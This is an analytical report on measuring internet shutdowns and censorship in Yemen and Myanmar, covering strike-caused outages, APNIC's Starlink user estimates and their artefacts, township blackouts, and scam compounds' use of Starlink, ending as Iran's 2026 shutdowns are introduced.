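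This establishes that the coalition hit the building, but Human Rights Watch does not explain the gap of more than two hours before the country went offline. Equipment that survived the blast may have run on batteries until they were flat, or a fire may have spread. The Houthis could also have switched the network off. AdenNet stayed up, but that doesn't rule out a shutdown, because neither an order from Sanaa nor a wrecked cable station would have taken AdenNet down. Still, the air strike is by far the most likely cause, because the site was the main landing point for YemenNet's international traffic and the loss of FALCON had already crippled the country once.

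Smaller strikes left much less of a trace. The Internet Society lists a regional outage of 266 days after coalition aircraft hit a communications network in Amran, north of Sanaa. The communications ministry, which one of the warring parties runs, said the outage affected more than 15 districts in four governorates. The Internet Society's entry warns that local outages are difficult to measure, so the ministry's statement is the main evidence.

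### A cyberattack and a cable cut in 2025

On 11 August 2025, attackers disrupted YemenNet's home broadband equipment. Cloudflare's review of that quarter shows traffic dropping at about 5:15 pm local time and recovering by 6 pm. The number of /24 blocks that YemenNet announced fell by as much as 41%, from 870 to 510, and stayed low for about an hour after the attack ended. The disruption therefore looks roughly twice as long in routing data as in traffic data. Cloudflare identified the cause by matching the disruption to outside reports of an attack.

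The following month, breaks in submarine cables slowed connections between Europe and Asia. Pakistan's main operator said the damage was near Jeddah, in Saudi waters, but Cloudflare later noted that it had apparently occurred in Yemeni waters, hundreds of kilometres to the south. Traffic fell by 25–30% in two Pakistani provinces and by up to 28% at one provider in the UAE. The median download speed at another UAE provider dropped from 25 to 9.8 megabits per second. Delays between Cloudflare's data centres in Mumbai and Frankfurt rose by about 30%.

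Cloudflare's account of the cable damage describes no disruption in Yemen. A cable can pass a country's coast without serving it. A longer delay shows only that a path has become slower or more roundabout, so locating the break requires the cable owners' equipment.

Repairs in these waters have since become harder to arrange. The New Indian Express' *Yemen's Houthis seize key Red Sea island* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Houthis captured an island in the middle of the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and gained control of the waterway. Cable ships working there will presumably need Houthi consent.

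### What people can open

Internet Monitor, a research project at Harvard University, tested for blocked sites on YemenNet and on providers in Saudi Arabia, Iran and the UAE between April 2016 and November 2017. Filtering expanded as the conflicts intensified. The researchers connected remotely, through relays inside each network, and looked for the notice that each provider shows in place of a banned page. This spared local volunteers the risk of running tests, but the method misses any site that a provider blocks by letting the connection time out.

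The Houthis inherited much of this apparatus. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2015 that YemenNet censored content for the authorities. Recorded Future later found one device running Netsweeper, a commercial web filter, on a YemenNet address, but could not identify any traffic passing through it. Recorded Future also cites reports from the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya that the Houthis had blocked WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and Telegram. Alhurra, a US-funded broadcaster, says its own site is among those the Houthis block or slow down.

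The evidence about AdenNet is much thinner. In October and early November 2018, Recorded Future saw a little traffic from AdenNet to servers that appeared to offer Tor or virtual private networks (VPNs), both of which people use to get around blocking. Companies and aid agencies also use VPNs, so this is weak evidence that AdenNet filtered anything. Tests from OONI's app would be better evidence if analysts kept the results from the two networks separate. Almost all the tests in a national average for Yemen would come from YemenNet, so the average would be a poor guide to what people can open in Aden.

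### Six million Starlink users

In September 2025, Starlink appeared to be Yemen's dominant new provider, with an estimated 59% of the country's internet users. The estimate comes from APNIC, which divides a country's users among its networks according to the advertisements each network receives. Huston published the figures, which cover about 60 days.

| Network | Ads shown | Share | Estimated users |
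|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 321,186 | 59.22% | 6,233,929 |
| YemenNet | 172,636 | 31.83% | 3,350,708 |
| AdenNet | 46,919 | 8.65% | 910,655 |
| Cloudflare | 1,467 | 0.27% | 28,647 |

The four networks received about 542,000 ads between them, and Starlink's 321,186 are 59% of that. APNIC's total for the country was about 10.5 million internet users, which gives Starlink 6.2 million. (The Cloudflare row probably consists of people using privacy services that send their traffic through that company.)

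Huston thought this extremely unlikely. The same method put Starlink's share of users in neighbouring Oman at 0.08%, and he expected the true figure for Yemen to be similar, which would mean about 8,000 people. Since the ads had gone to Starlink addresses, he suspected that the location data was wrong. Starlink publishes a list assigning each block of its addresses to a country. The list has no category for the open sea, so a sailor on a passing ship could be counted as a resident of Yemen.

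Huston doubted that shipping could explain all of it, because he did not think crews could account for some 50,000 ads a day. His own table implies only about 5,400 a day, but shipping cannot explain that number either. He put traffic through the Suez Canal at 60 ships a day. If each ship spends three days in the Red Sea with a crew of 25, about 4,500 sailors are there at any time. APNIC shows 35 million ads a day to roughly five billion internet users, so 4,500 sailors should receive about 30 a day.

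He also suggested that people were using Yemeni terminals outside Yemen. Starlink's map showed that the company could operate in Yemen but not in Saudi Arabia. A reseller could register a dish in Yemen and ship it across the border, and its Saudi user would then appear in Yemen's statistics.

Yemen was one of 21 countries and territories where Starlink users received more than 10% of the ads. Huston decided to override Starlink's location data for all of them except Pitcairn and label the users "unclassified", so that they would no longer distort national figures.

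### The advertisements that disappeared

On 24 November 2025 Huston added an update that largely withdrew this explanation. The number of ads reaching YemenNet's customers had fallen by 90% in early May. The Houthis had banned Google's advertising on the network, and APNIC buys its ads through Google. YemenNet had probably kept most of its users, but APNIC could no longer count them, so the other networks' estimated share grew.

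The announcement of the ban that Huston cites is from 30 June, almost two months after the ads vanished. The Houthis may have enforced the ban before announcing it, or something else may have started the fall. A real loss of customers would also have reduced the number of ads, and Huston acknowledged that he had no other data to check whether this had happened.

To correct the estimate, he used AdenNet as a yardstick. In the first months of 2025, before the ads disappeared, AdenNet had received a steady 2.03% of the ads shown in Yemen. Suppose that it still had 2.03% of the country's 10.5 million users in September, or about 214,000 people. Each of its 46,919 ads then represented about 4.55 people. Applying the same ratio to Starlink gives

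321,186 × 4.55 ≈ 1.46 million users,

or 14% of the total. YemenNet gets nearly all of the remainder, about 84%.

A cruder calculation gives almost the same result. If YemenNet's 172,636 ads were a tenth of the normal number, adding the missing nine tenths would reduce Starlink's share to 15% and AdenNet's to 2.2%, close to AdenNet's share before the ban.

Both versions depend on AdenNet having changed little since the spring. If its user base had doubled by September, Starlink's corrected share would also double, to 28%. The daily estimates are also much noisier than before, because they now rest on about 600 AdenNet ads a day, whereas APNIC previously had some 28,000 for the whole country. Huston called the result "not exactly satisfactory".

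A Starlink failure that summer provides a rough check on the 14% figure. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Cloudflare's traffic from Yemen fell by about 50%. If 14% of users produced half the traffic, each of them must have generated about six times as much as the average person on another network. That is possible, given how slow and unreliable the alternatives are, but 14% could also be too low. The drop is very hard to reconcile with Huston's original guess of less than 0.1%.

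The failure doesn't show where the dishes were, because Cloudflare also assigns traffic to countries by IP address. Many were probably in Yemen, though. Starlink lets customers on some plans resell access as a public hotspot, so one dish may serve a whole street. In April 2025 the Houthis ordered everyone in their territory to surrender their terminals by 1 May, which suggests they thought the terminals were common. Almontasaf Net's *Corruption and mismanagement are causing Starlink to fail in government areas* (2026), also in Arabic, reports criticism of how the recognised government has handled the service, though poor management doesn't rule out a large number of users.

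Starlink's sudden dominance in Yemen's figures came mostly from the loss of YemenNet's ads. The raw counts would have shown this immediately, because YemenNet's count fell by 90% in May.

Huston concluded that Starlink's location data were more trustworthy than he had thought, and restored them for all 20 countries. The evidence from Yemen doesn't justify doing so for every country. A Houthi ban on advertising cannot explain why Starlink had 92% of users in Tuvalu or 81% in Kiribati, where Huston had attributed its share to passing ships and yachts. In Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, Starlink appeared to have 100% of users, based on 726 ads, because other databases list addresses there under Norway and only Starlink's list uses Svalbard's own country code.

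The restored data also include Sudan and Myanmar. In the September table, Starlink had 19% of users in Sudan, about 3.5 million people, and 14% in Myanmar. Starlink had no licence in either country, but its list assigned addresses to both. Traffic from the Sudanese addresses reached the internet through a ground station in Mombasa, Kenya. The update and the July failure, which also cut Sudan's traffic by about half, both weaken the case that Starlink's Sudanese share is inflated.

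## Myanmar: from national curfews to local blackouts that national figures miss

Myanmar's army seized power early on 1 February 2021, arrested the civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and had nearly all of the country's internet offline by the first weekend. When an earlier junta cut off the internet in 2007, the country had only two providers, both state-controlled. By 2021 it had four mobile operators, including Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo, and several broadband companies. By number of providers alone, Myanmar should have been much harder to disconnect than Syria or Yemen.

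Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*, followed the next three months using IODA's three signals to find outages and OONI's tests to find blocked websites. They got user traffic data from Kentik, a company that analyses traffic records for large telecoms firms and websites. About half of Kentik's 300 or so customers let it use their records in combined statistics, and it supplied a total for each network in Myanmar. Public routing archives helped explain a separate incident involving Twitter's addresses.

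| Event in 2021 | IODA | Kentik traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Coup-day outage, 1 February | Clear in routes and ping replies, faint in the telescope | Faint nationally, clear for individual networks |
| 28-hour outage from 6 February | Clear, but some networks seem to stay connected | Almost none |
| Nightly cuts, mid-February to 28 April | Clear, but some networks seem to stay connected | Almost none |
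| Mobile data ban from 15 March | Not visible | Clear |

### The coup and the curfew

At 3:30 am on the day of the coup, the number of /24 blocks with a visible route began to fall, from 695 to 376, a 46% loss. Kentik's national traffic total showed a much smaller drop because few people are online at that hour.

Telenor and Ooredoo lost service at 3:30 am. The army's operator, Mytel, and the state-owned MPT lost almost all connectivity about three hours later, while two broadband companies, Frontiir and YTP, had no significant outage. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the army had no single switch for cutting off every provider, and that each company received its orders, or acted on them, at a different time.

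Coordination improved quickly. In the 28-hour outage the following weekend, providers still went offline at slightly different times but mostly came back together. Then, for 72 nights, service stopped at 1 am and usually returned at 9 am, at identical times on most networks, for a total of about 24 days offline. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that such synchrony could serve as a measure of how firmly a new regime controls a country. But a fixed nightly timetable is also much easier to follow than an order phoned in during a coup, so the closer timing may partly reflect a simpler task.

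During these longer cuts, part of the country still looked connected in IODA's routing and ping data, while Kentik recorded almost no traffic. Routers and other equipment were probably answering the pings. Traffic was therefore the better guide to how many people had lost access, while IODA's data was better for pinpointing when each network went down.

On 15 March the junta restricted mobile data around the clock, but IODA's signals did not change. In Kentik's figures, traffic at the four mobile operators dropped and stayed low even during the day, while a large fixed-line provider lost traffic only during the nightly cuts, so a general fall in internet use is an unlikely explanation. Internet Society also found the effect in traffic to Google. The mobile restriction may have been the most disruptive of all, because phones were the usual way to get online in Myanmar.

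### Blocked sites and a stray route

Operators began blocking Facebook on 4 February and Twitter a day later. Before the coup they had mostly blocked sites by tampering with the domain name system, but OONI's tests showed that they were now mainly blocking IP addresses. This method is cruder because unrelated sites often share an address. Late that month four networks blocked a Google address, which made Snapchat and several small sites unreachable. Another blocked address may have served more than 10,000 websites. The operator Frontiir blocked one of Facebook's addresses but left another open.

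On 5 February the provider Campana Mythic announced a route to a /24 range of Twitter addresses, apparently to block its own customers' access by discarding their packets. The announcement leaked to networks in Singapore and Vietnam, which passed it on, and some Twitter traffic from other countries went to Myanmar instead. Padmanabhan and colleagues learned privately that the leak was an accident.

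Blocking has since become more thorough. Progressive Voice's *Only in Myanmar* (2025) describes a firewall that blocks VPNs in the towns that still have internet access. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta escalates internet censorship to unprecedented levels during national elections* (2026) reports that 98% of attempts to reach Facebook failed during the election campaign, as did 88% for X and 81% for Instagram. The underlying study, Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025 6 elections*, used 198,000 measurements, each made over a particular operator's network. Townships with no service produce no measurements, so these percentages cover only the connected parts of the country.

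VPNs also distort traffic data. If a woman in Yangon uses a VPN server in Singapore, her requests count as Singaporean. If the junta then blocks the VPN and she goes back to an ordinary connection, Myanmar's recorded traffic rises even though she can open fewer sites.

### From the country to the township

Local shutdowns in Myanmar began before the coup. The elected government cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states in June 2019, and Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2020) put the number affected a year later at more than a million. After the national blackouts of early 2021, the junta returned to local shutdowns. Freedom House describes localised restrictions ahead of attacks on opposition forces. By then the junta had a firmer hold on the operators, because it controlled two directly and had forced the sale of the other two to companies linked to the military.

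National measurements largely missed the local blackouts. OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* found no reports of a major outage in IODA's and Google's data from January to June 2022. Yet Access Now counted at least one shutdown that year in each of the country's 330 townships, and said that more than 50 would have been offline for over a year. Hpakant township in Kachin state had reportedly been cut off for more than 18 months. Access Now said in a June 2022 statement, which Scoop published as *Internet Shutdowns Hide Atrocities*, that people in the Sagaing region had service for only a few hours every few days.

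The resistance also destroyed infrastructure. *No End in Sight* (2024), a study by the Myanmar Internet Project, a local monitoring group, collected reports of 305 phone towers destroyed from 2021 to 2023. About 95% belonged to Mytel. News reports attributed roughly three quarters of the attacks to resistance forces, which wanted to deprive the army of revenue and reuse the metal for weapons.

Tower destruction and shutdowns were concentrated in different places. Mandalay had 18% of the destroyed towers but less than 4% of the shutdowns the group recorded in those years. Rakhine had almost no tower damage, yet 17 of its townships lost internet access. Destroyed towers therefore cannot explain Rakhine's outages, but orders from the junta may not explain all of them either. A technology expert there described fibre broken along with roads and bridges, and generator fuel costing up to 25,000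 kyats a litre. He said companies wanted to repair the cables but could not get permission. An outage that begins with a broken cable and continues because the authorities refuse to allow repairs is hard to classify as either damage or a shutdown.

Some outages are unexplained. Burma News International's *No Internet or Phone Service in Tanintharyi Region Townships* describes a long MPT outage in a few southern townships while the company's service in nearby districts kept working. MPT told reporters it was trying to fix the problem but gave no cause.

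### Why a national chart misses a town

Suppose a town normally produces 0.5% of Myanmar's traffic. The country has about 33 million internet users, so the town would have some 167,000 of them if everyone used the internet equally. If the national total on a normal Tuesday evening is 1,000 units, the town supplies five of them. If every connection in the town fails, the total falls to 995.

But the total varies from one Tuesday evening to the next. A football match, heavy rain or a power cut in Yangon could move it by 3%, or 30 units, in either direction, which is six times the drop from losing the whole town.

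Averaging over many days helps, but slowly. If daily totals have a standard deviation of 3% and vary independently, the difference between the average of *n* days before the cut and *n* days after it has a standard error of

3% × √(2/*n*).

For a 0.5% drop to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be 288, so an analyst would need more than nine months of data on each side of the cut, with nothing else changing in the meantime. The drop would be easier to detect if many towns went dark together. Twelve towns of this size would lower traffic by 6%, but it would take more than 40 to trigger IODA's alert for ping replies, even if each had a proportional share of the responding blocks.

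A town whose people mostly use phones shows up in national figures far less than its share of the population would suggest. An operator might put 25,600 phones from all over the north behind one /24 block, 100 to each address, with 2,000 of those phones in the town. When the town's towers shut down, each address loses about eight of its 100 phones and the other 92 stay online. The block stays in the routing table, any equipment that answered pings still answers them, and the telescope can still receive unsolicited traffic from the same addresses.

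Measured traffic falls when a town goes offline, but the data don't show where the loss happened. As in Darfur, a geolocation database may place phones at their operator's main site, so a cut in Sagaing could appear as a slight dip in Yangon. OONI labels its results by country and network, so they can't identify a town either. Jamming is even harder to detect from abroad, because it interrupts the radio link between phone and tower and leaves everything else running.

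When a government announces a local shutdown, researchers can document it without measurements. Internet Society (2026) recorded a shutdown in five districts of the Indian state of Manipur in April 2026, citing the state government's published order. In Myanmar, records of township shutdowns come mostly from news reports and local contacts.

### Shutdowns without an end

Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* lists 75 shutdowns, in 33 countries, that carried over from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. Some of these are blocks on particular platforms. In October 2026, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warned in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns were increasing every year. They drew on anonymous testimony from Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and elsewhere, collected between 2024 and 2026. According to CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns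 Across Conflict Regions*, they argue that people may still be unable to use the internet after officials announce that a shutdown is over. Damaged equipment, intermittent service and continuing restrictions make it hard to date a shutdown's end.

The Myanmar Internet Project's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026) reports that partial Mytel coverage returned to a few townships in Kachin, including the state capital, Myitkyina, in July 2026, after nearly two years of a state-wide blackout. Shwegu, another Kachin township, had no working lines at all in June. In Katha, in Sagaing, the operator Atom resumed service in May, and the report mentions no other company doing so. A person with the right SIM card may therefore be back online while a neighbour is not. In the southern township of Dawei, the network was running, but many people's phones no longer worked on it because they had not paid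 a tax under the junta's new handset register.

IODA's seven-day median works well for nightly curfews. Eight hours offline each night leave two thirds of the week's readings normal, so each new cut can trigger an alert. But a place like Sagaing, with four hours of service every three days, is offline 94% of the time. The outage becomes the baseline, as in Zalingei in Sudan, so even a separate signal for that place would trigger no alert when service went off again.

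Using a fixed baseline, such as January 2021, creates a different error. Suppose a town had 100,000 people online before the war. Half have fled, and a third of those who stayed now use Starlink. If the mobile operators restored full service tomorrow, they would have about 33,000 users there, and the chart would show a recovery to only 33% of the baseline. An analyst could easily mistake this for a continuing shutdown.

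Nobody knows how many people have moved to Starlink. Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink's Policy* estimates that 13 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, rely on it. The 14% share in APNIC's September 2025 table would be fewer than five million people. Both could be roughly right, since about 100 people may share a terminal, many of them only occasionally, and some terminals are registered in other countries. In July 2026 many terminals stopped working in Karenni, Rakhine and Sagaing as Starlink enforced its territorial rules. Starlink then ended its roaming service on 17 August, amid pressure over scam compounds' use of Starlink. This was a new blackout for places with no other connection, but it would not have changed any Myanmar operator's routes or ping replies.

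### What local monitors record

The Myanmar Internet Project compiles its lists from independent media, local Telegram channels and watchdog groups, and checks incidents with people on the ground where it is safe. Its counts and those of other groups are hard to reconcile.

| Source | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now | All 330 townships, at least once | 2022 |
| Myanmar Internet Project | 105 shutdowns in 73 townships | 2025 |
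| Rosson and Anthonio | 95 shutdowns | 2025 |
| DMG | 132 townships | February 2021 to February 2026 |

DMG (2026), a news outlet that covers Rakhine, gives a five-year total far below Access Now's figure for 2022 alone. Access Now may have included nationwide restrictions. Fulcrum says nearly 40% of townships have an intermittent or complete shutdown every month. It may have mistaken the five-year total of 132 for a monthly figure, since 132 is exactly 40% of Myanmar's 330 townships.

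Counting only new shutdowns also makes the worst-affected states look among the least affected. The Myanmar Internet Project's *2025 Yearly Report on Digital Repression in Myanmar* (2026) records cuts in only one township in Rakhine and one in Karenni, though both states had heavy fighting. Almost all of Rakhine had been offline since 2024, and most of Karenni since 2023, so there was little left to disconnect. Access Now's new dashboard of shutdowns still in force should help, because it lists a place for as long as that place stays offline.

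The local lists include events that no observatory measures. In nearly half of the 105 cases in 2025, the junta cut phone service in an area that already had no internet. The Myanmar Internet Project also recorded 13 occasions that year when armed groups opposed to the junta restricted internet access, including Starlink, most often citing the danger of air strikes.

Local reports can also show how shutdowns affect people. In January 2025, while the junta was bombing nearby towns, its forces cut internet and phone lines in Tamu, a township on the Indian border. An aid worker said that people there watch their phones and run to the shelters when the signal drops. Rosson and Anthonio took the case from the Myanmar Internet Project and Athan, another local group. Freedom House also cites the Myanmar Internet Project, so international reports may agree because they rely on the same few local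 researchers.

Burma News International's *94% of Airstrike Deaths Occur in Internet Shutdown Areas* (2026) gives the group's count of 423 air strikes and 728 deaths in the first three months of that year, with 94% of the deaths in areas without internet. The group takes this as evidence that the junta cuts communications while it attacks, but the percentage would be high even if nobody had timed a cut to a raid, because the army bombs the areas it is fighting over and many of those had been offline for years. Cases such as Tamu, where service stopped during an offensive, are better evidence of coordination.

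### What the operators can see

In September 2025 the activist group Justice For Myanmar published *Silk Road of Surveillance*, based on a large leak of documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's national firewall. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*, the documents describe Geedge equipment in 26 data centres, with 13 telecoms providers involved and the junta's National Cyber Security Center in overall control. The system covers about 33.4 million users.

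According to the Myanmar Internet Project, the firewall equipment inspects packets, identifies and blocks VPNs, and builds profiles of users. Justice For Myanmar says it can also follow one person's traffic and locate mobile subscribers in real time. To do this, the system must link traffic to a particular subscriber, which IODA and Cloudflare can't do when subscribers share addresses. An official with access to the system could presumably watch a township's phones go offline one by one. The system would not cover Starlink traffic that bypasses Myanmar's operators.

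Even without Geedge, an operator knows far more about its network than any observatory does. Its control-room staff can normally see how many phones each tower is serving, and they get an alarm when mains power fails or a fibre link breaks. An MPT engineer could probably have explained the Tanintharyi outage in a few minutes.

The leak is good evidence of what the equipment can do and where Geedge supplied it, but weaker evidence of how often officials use each function. A law passed in July 2026 requires operators to keep call records and subscribers' locations for the state. These records could show when a township lost service and which phones were there at the time, but the junta controls access to them.

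## Myanmar's scam compounds: a hidden industry that appeared in provider statistics

Around Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, criminal groups run guarded compounds whose workers defraud people online, often through fake romances and investments. AFP's *Myanmar scam centres booming despite crackdown, using Musk's Starlink* (2025) cites a 2023 UN estimate that the groups may be forcing as many as 120,000 people in Myanmar into this work. Many of the compounds used Starlink, which rose to first place in APNIC's estimates of the country's internet market in the summer of 2025. This case is the closest real test of whether a large illicit operation in a lawless area shows up in public connectivity data.

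### From Thai cables to satellite dishes

The compounds originally got their electricity, mobile signal and broadband from Thailand. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes how the Thai regulator began reviewing border phone towers in May 2024 to stop their signals crossing into Myanmar. In February 2025 Thailand cut power and cross-border internet service to five zones that contained compounds. Under pressure from China, Thailand and Myanmar, the militias that protect the compounds promised to "eradicate" them and freed about 7,000 people.

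While the compounds used Thai networks, phones inside them would have had Thai IP addresses, so Cloudflare and APNIC would have counted the workers as users in Thailand. Even 120,000 extra people would barely change the count in a country with tens of millions of internet users. But Thai investigators sometimes noticed surges in internet use and traced them to illegal cables running across the border. They presumably had traffic records for particular lines, which no public observatory has.

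After the February cuts, the compounds relied more on satellite dishes. In *The Monthly Roundup*, a newsletter from the Australian research institute ASPI, Ruser describes a satellite image from 18 February that shows more than 1,000 Starlink dishes on the roofs of KK Park, the largest compound. Thai intelligence put the number above 2,000 by May.

### A rise that began too late

Starlink first appeared in APNIC's list of Myanmar's providers in late April 2025, in 56th place. It reached first place on 26 June and held it every day from 3 July to 1 October. In Huston's September table, Starlink addresses assigned to Myanmar had received 237,004 advertisements in 60 days, which corresponded to 14% of the country's internet users, or about 2.9 million people.

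People in Myanmar must have started using Starlink before late April, because the satellite image of KK Park was taken two months earlier. An observer quoted in The Nation's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* said that dishes had been appearing on compound buildings since 2023. Starlink's estimated share in Sudan was likewise 0% that month, long after terminals had begun to spread there.

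Starlink may have begun assigning addresses to the two countries at about that time, or APNIC may have begun using those assignments. Either change would explain both cases. Before then, APNIC probably counted Myanmar's users under other countries. DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* reports that people register their terminals in places where Starlink has a licence, and Huston found that Myanmar's Starlink traffic joins the wider internet in Singapore.

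The speed of the rise also fits this explanation. Huston told APNIC's podcast that he calculates market shares over a 60-day sliding window. If a large number of existing users had switched overnight to being counted under Myanmar in late April, the published share would have climbed for 60 days and levelled off in late June. Starlink took first place about two months after it entered the list. Some of the climb may have been real growth, but the change in counting alone could explain the rankings.

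### A fall that began too early

Starlink dropped to fourth place on 9 November 2025, and by the next day its share was below 7%. AFP's *Starlink, utilised by Myanmar scam centres, sees usage fall nationwide* (2025) reported these figures as a collapse in use since the end of September. It also described the army's raids on KK Park and SpaceX's decision to disable terminals near the compounds. AFP did not say that these actions caused the fall, but a reader could easily conclude that the crackdown had halved Starlink's customer base.

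Starlink's fall began before the crackdown, and it had already lost first place at the start of October. *Starlink a lifeline for Myanmar scam compounds, report*, published by the news site Protos soon after AFP's investigation that month, put it second with 12.37%, behind a provider with 13.7%. Residents quoted in Independent Mon News Agency's *Residents along Thai-Myanmar border face renewed internet blackouts* dated the disconnections from 16 October, and FRONTLINE dates the raid on KK Park to 19 October. Dawn (2025) reported SpaceX's announcement on 22 October that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals.

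The override that Huston had introduced at the end of September because of Yemen's figures also covered Myanmar. New ads shown at Starlink's Myanmar addresses no longer counted towards the country, but earlier ones stayed in the figures for 60 days, so the share fell gradually. In mid-October, four weeks before AFP's second article, APNIC (2025) announced that the effect would be gradual. The article does not mention the change.

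It is possible to calculate how far the share should have fallen from this change alone. Suppose that Starlink's users had been receiving 14 of every 100 ads in Myanmar and everyone else received the other 86. After *d* days of reclassification, Starlink's share would be

14 × (1 − *d*/60) / [86 + 14 × (1 − *d*/60)].

By 10 November, 41 days after 30 September, this gives 4.9%, even if every terminal in the country was still working. The change was therefore more than enough to take the share below 7%. If it took effect on 7 October instead, the formula gives 12.4% for 15 October and 6.6% for 10 November, which fits both published figures. (The date of the first of those figures is approximate, so the match may be partly luck.)

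If the override worked as Huston described, the crackdown could not have contributed to the fall, because APNIC had stopped counting new ads seen by Starlink users towards Myanmar before SpaceX disabled the terminals. The share that AFP reported for 10 November came from ads people saw in September and perhaps the first days of October.

The crackdown also came too late to cause such a fall by itself. Even if Huston had changed nothing and every Starlink terminal in Myanmar had gone offline on 16 October, the window on 10 November would still have contained 35 normal days, and the share would have been 8.7%.

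Huston removed the override on 24 November and restored the original figures, as he explained in APNIC's *A second look at geolocation and Starlink* (2025). The Internet Society's *Internet Market Competition in 2026* (2026), which relies on APNIC's estimates, placed Starlink among Myanmar's five largest providers on 1 April 2026. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* later called Starlink the largest.

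The return to the top would be expected if most of the fall had been an artefact, but new terminals could also have replaced the disabled ones. The daily number of ads reaching Starlink's Myanmar addresses that autumn would show how much use changed, but AFP's article gives only shares and rankings.

### How much of the 14% was the scam industry?

If all 120,000 people in the UN estimate had used Starlink, they would have been about 4% of its 2.9 million estimated users in Myanmar and 0.6% of everyone online there. Scam workers may see more ads than ordinary people because they operate several phones or accounts. If each worker counted as five users, the compounds would make up about a fifth of Starlink's total.

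Other habits would make the compounds less visible. AP found that some of their connections ran through companies that rent out servers, such as Oracle and DigitalOcean. This is consistent with the use of VPNs, and ads shown to people using a VPN would not have been included in Starlink's count.

Most of Starlink's users in Myanmar were probably ordinary people. The Myanmar Internet Project, cited by the Stimson Center, found that 80 of 330 places had no conventional internet access, which left millions of people dependent on satellites. Schools, clinics and resistance forces also used Starlink. At Fulcrum's figure of about 100 users per terminal, 2.9 million people would need about 29,000 terminals. The 2,500 that SpaceX disabled would be about 9% of that total.

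### What identified the compounds

Satellite images showed where the dishes were and how quickly the sites were growing. AFP compared images from March and September 2025 and found dozens of buildings at KK Park that were new or being altered. Its drone footage showed rows of dishes on the roofs. Ruser describes about 100 terminals at a compound in Lawksawk, 200 kilometres from the border.

Workers provided the evidence of what people were doing inside the compounds, which dishes on a roof can't show. Many told AFP that bosses beat them and made them work long hours. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound, smuggled out records and gave them to AP. They showed that he had targeted about 50,000 people in a month. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and often chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, using software built on American AI models.

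Phone location data linked the buildings to their internet providers. Many phone apps record the device's position and pass it to the advertising industry, which sells the records. Each record in the data that AP used contained a device's coordinates and IP address. An analyst can select the records from inside a compound and look up which company holds each IP address. C4ADS (2025), a research group in Washington, had already used such data in March 2025 to track devices as they moved between compounds.

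The anti-trafficking organisation International Justice Mission counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The Stimson Center treats this as growth after Thailand's cuts in February, but it is unclear from two readings a year apart how much of the increase came before then. The number doesn't measure dishes or workers, and its closeness to the 2,500 terminals that SpaceX disabled looks like a coincidence.

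AP later analysed 202,013 connections from four compounds, recorded in several periods between February 2025 and January 2026. AP warns in its methodology that the data include only devices with location services on, and that a security company found ad fraud in the sample, with devices generating fake ad views. AP removed the cases it knew about. The records also cannot show what a user was doing, so they are most useful alongside testimony and photographs.

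Most equipment seizures came later. On 21 November 2025, the Karen National Union, a rebel group, stormed another compound, Shunda Park. PBS reports that the group collected 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards, and gave them to Thai investigators.

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Dishes begin to appear on compound buildings |
| July 2024 | Erin West, then a prosecutor in California, warns Starlink that scam syndicates are using its dishes |
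| 18 February 2025 | A satellite image shows over 1,000 dishes at KK Park |
| April 2025 | Phone data include 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds |
| Late April 2025 | Starlink enters APNIC's list for Myanmar |
| 26 June 2025 | Starlink reaches first place |
| 14 October 2025 | AFP publishes its investigation |
| November 2025 | Rebels seize phones and computers at Shunda Park |

Some of these findings became public well after the dates in the table. But according to the Stimson Center, a journalistic investigation published just after Thailand's February cuts had found Starlink in wide use at the compounds. That was about two months before Starlink entered APNIC's list.

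APNIC's ranking indicated that a company with no licence in Myanmar had more users there than any local operator, which neither a photograph of one compound nor a worker's account could establish. But it did not show who those users were, what they were doing or where in the country they were. Based on the ranking alone, the junta's shutdowns were as good an explanation as the scam compounds, and for most of the users that explanation was probably right.

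Starlink appeared in these figures because many people were viewing pages and apps that carried Google's ads. If the same dishes had carried just as much traffic for machines that never load ads, APNIC's count would have been zero.

### Back to cables

The compounds survived the crackdown of autumn 2025. International Justice Mission identified at least 25 sites that had appeared or grown substantially since then. AP found Starlink addresses at at least 13 of them between March and the end of May 2026, though its sample may have missed others.

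Local service providers estimate that the July 2026 deactivations affected more than 20% of the Starlink terminals in use in Myanmar. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reports that compounds south of Myawaddy then moved to fibre-optic cable from the town, having paid up to ten times the normal price for terminals. Their traffic may now be mixed with that of a local or Thai operator's other customers. A lower Starlink share in late 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that the scam industry had shrunk.

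Many civilians have no cable to switch to. On 7 November 2026, military aircraft bombed a school and nearby houses in a village in Kani township, Sagaing, killing 11 people, including four children. A resident told Radio Free Asia that resistance forces had learned of the target and sent a warning online, but the village had no working Starlink connection (*No internet, no advance warning*, 2026). The resident said that about a month earlier, a warning had reached another village in time for people to leave, and nobody died.

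## Iran in 2026: a shutdown that left the routes in place

Iran's government kept control of the national network throughout 2026 and twice used that control to cut about 90 million people off from the rest of the internet. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests over living costs. The second began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes, and lasted until late May.

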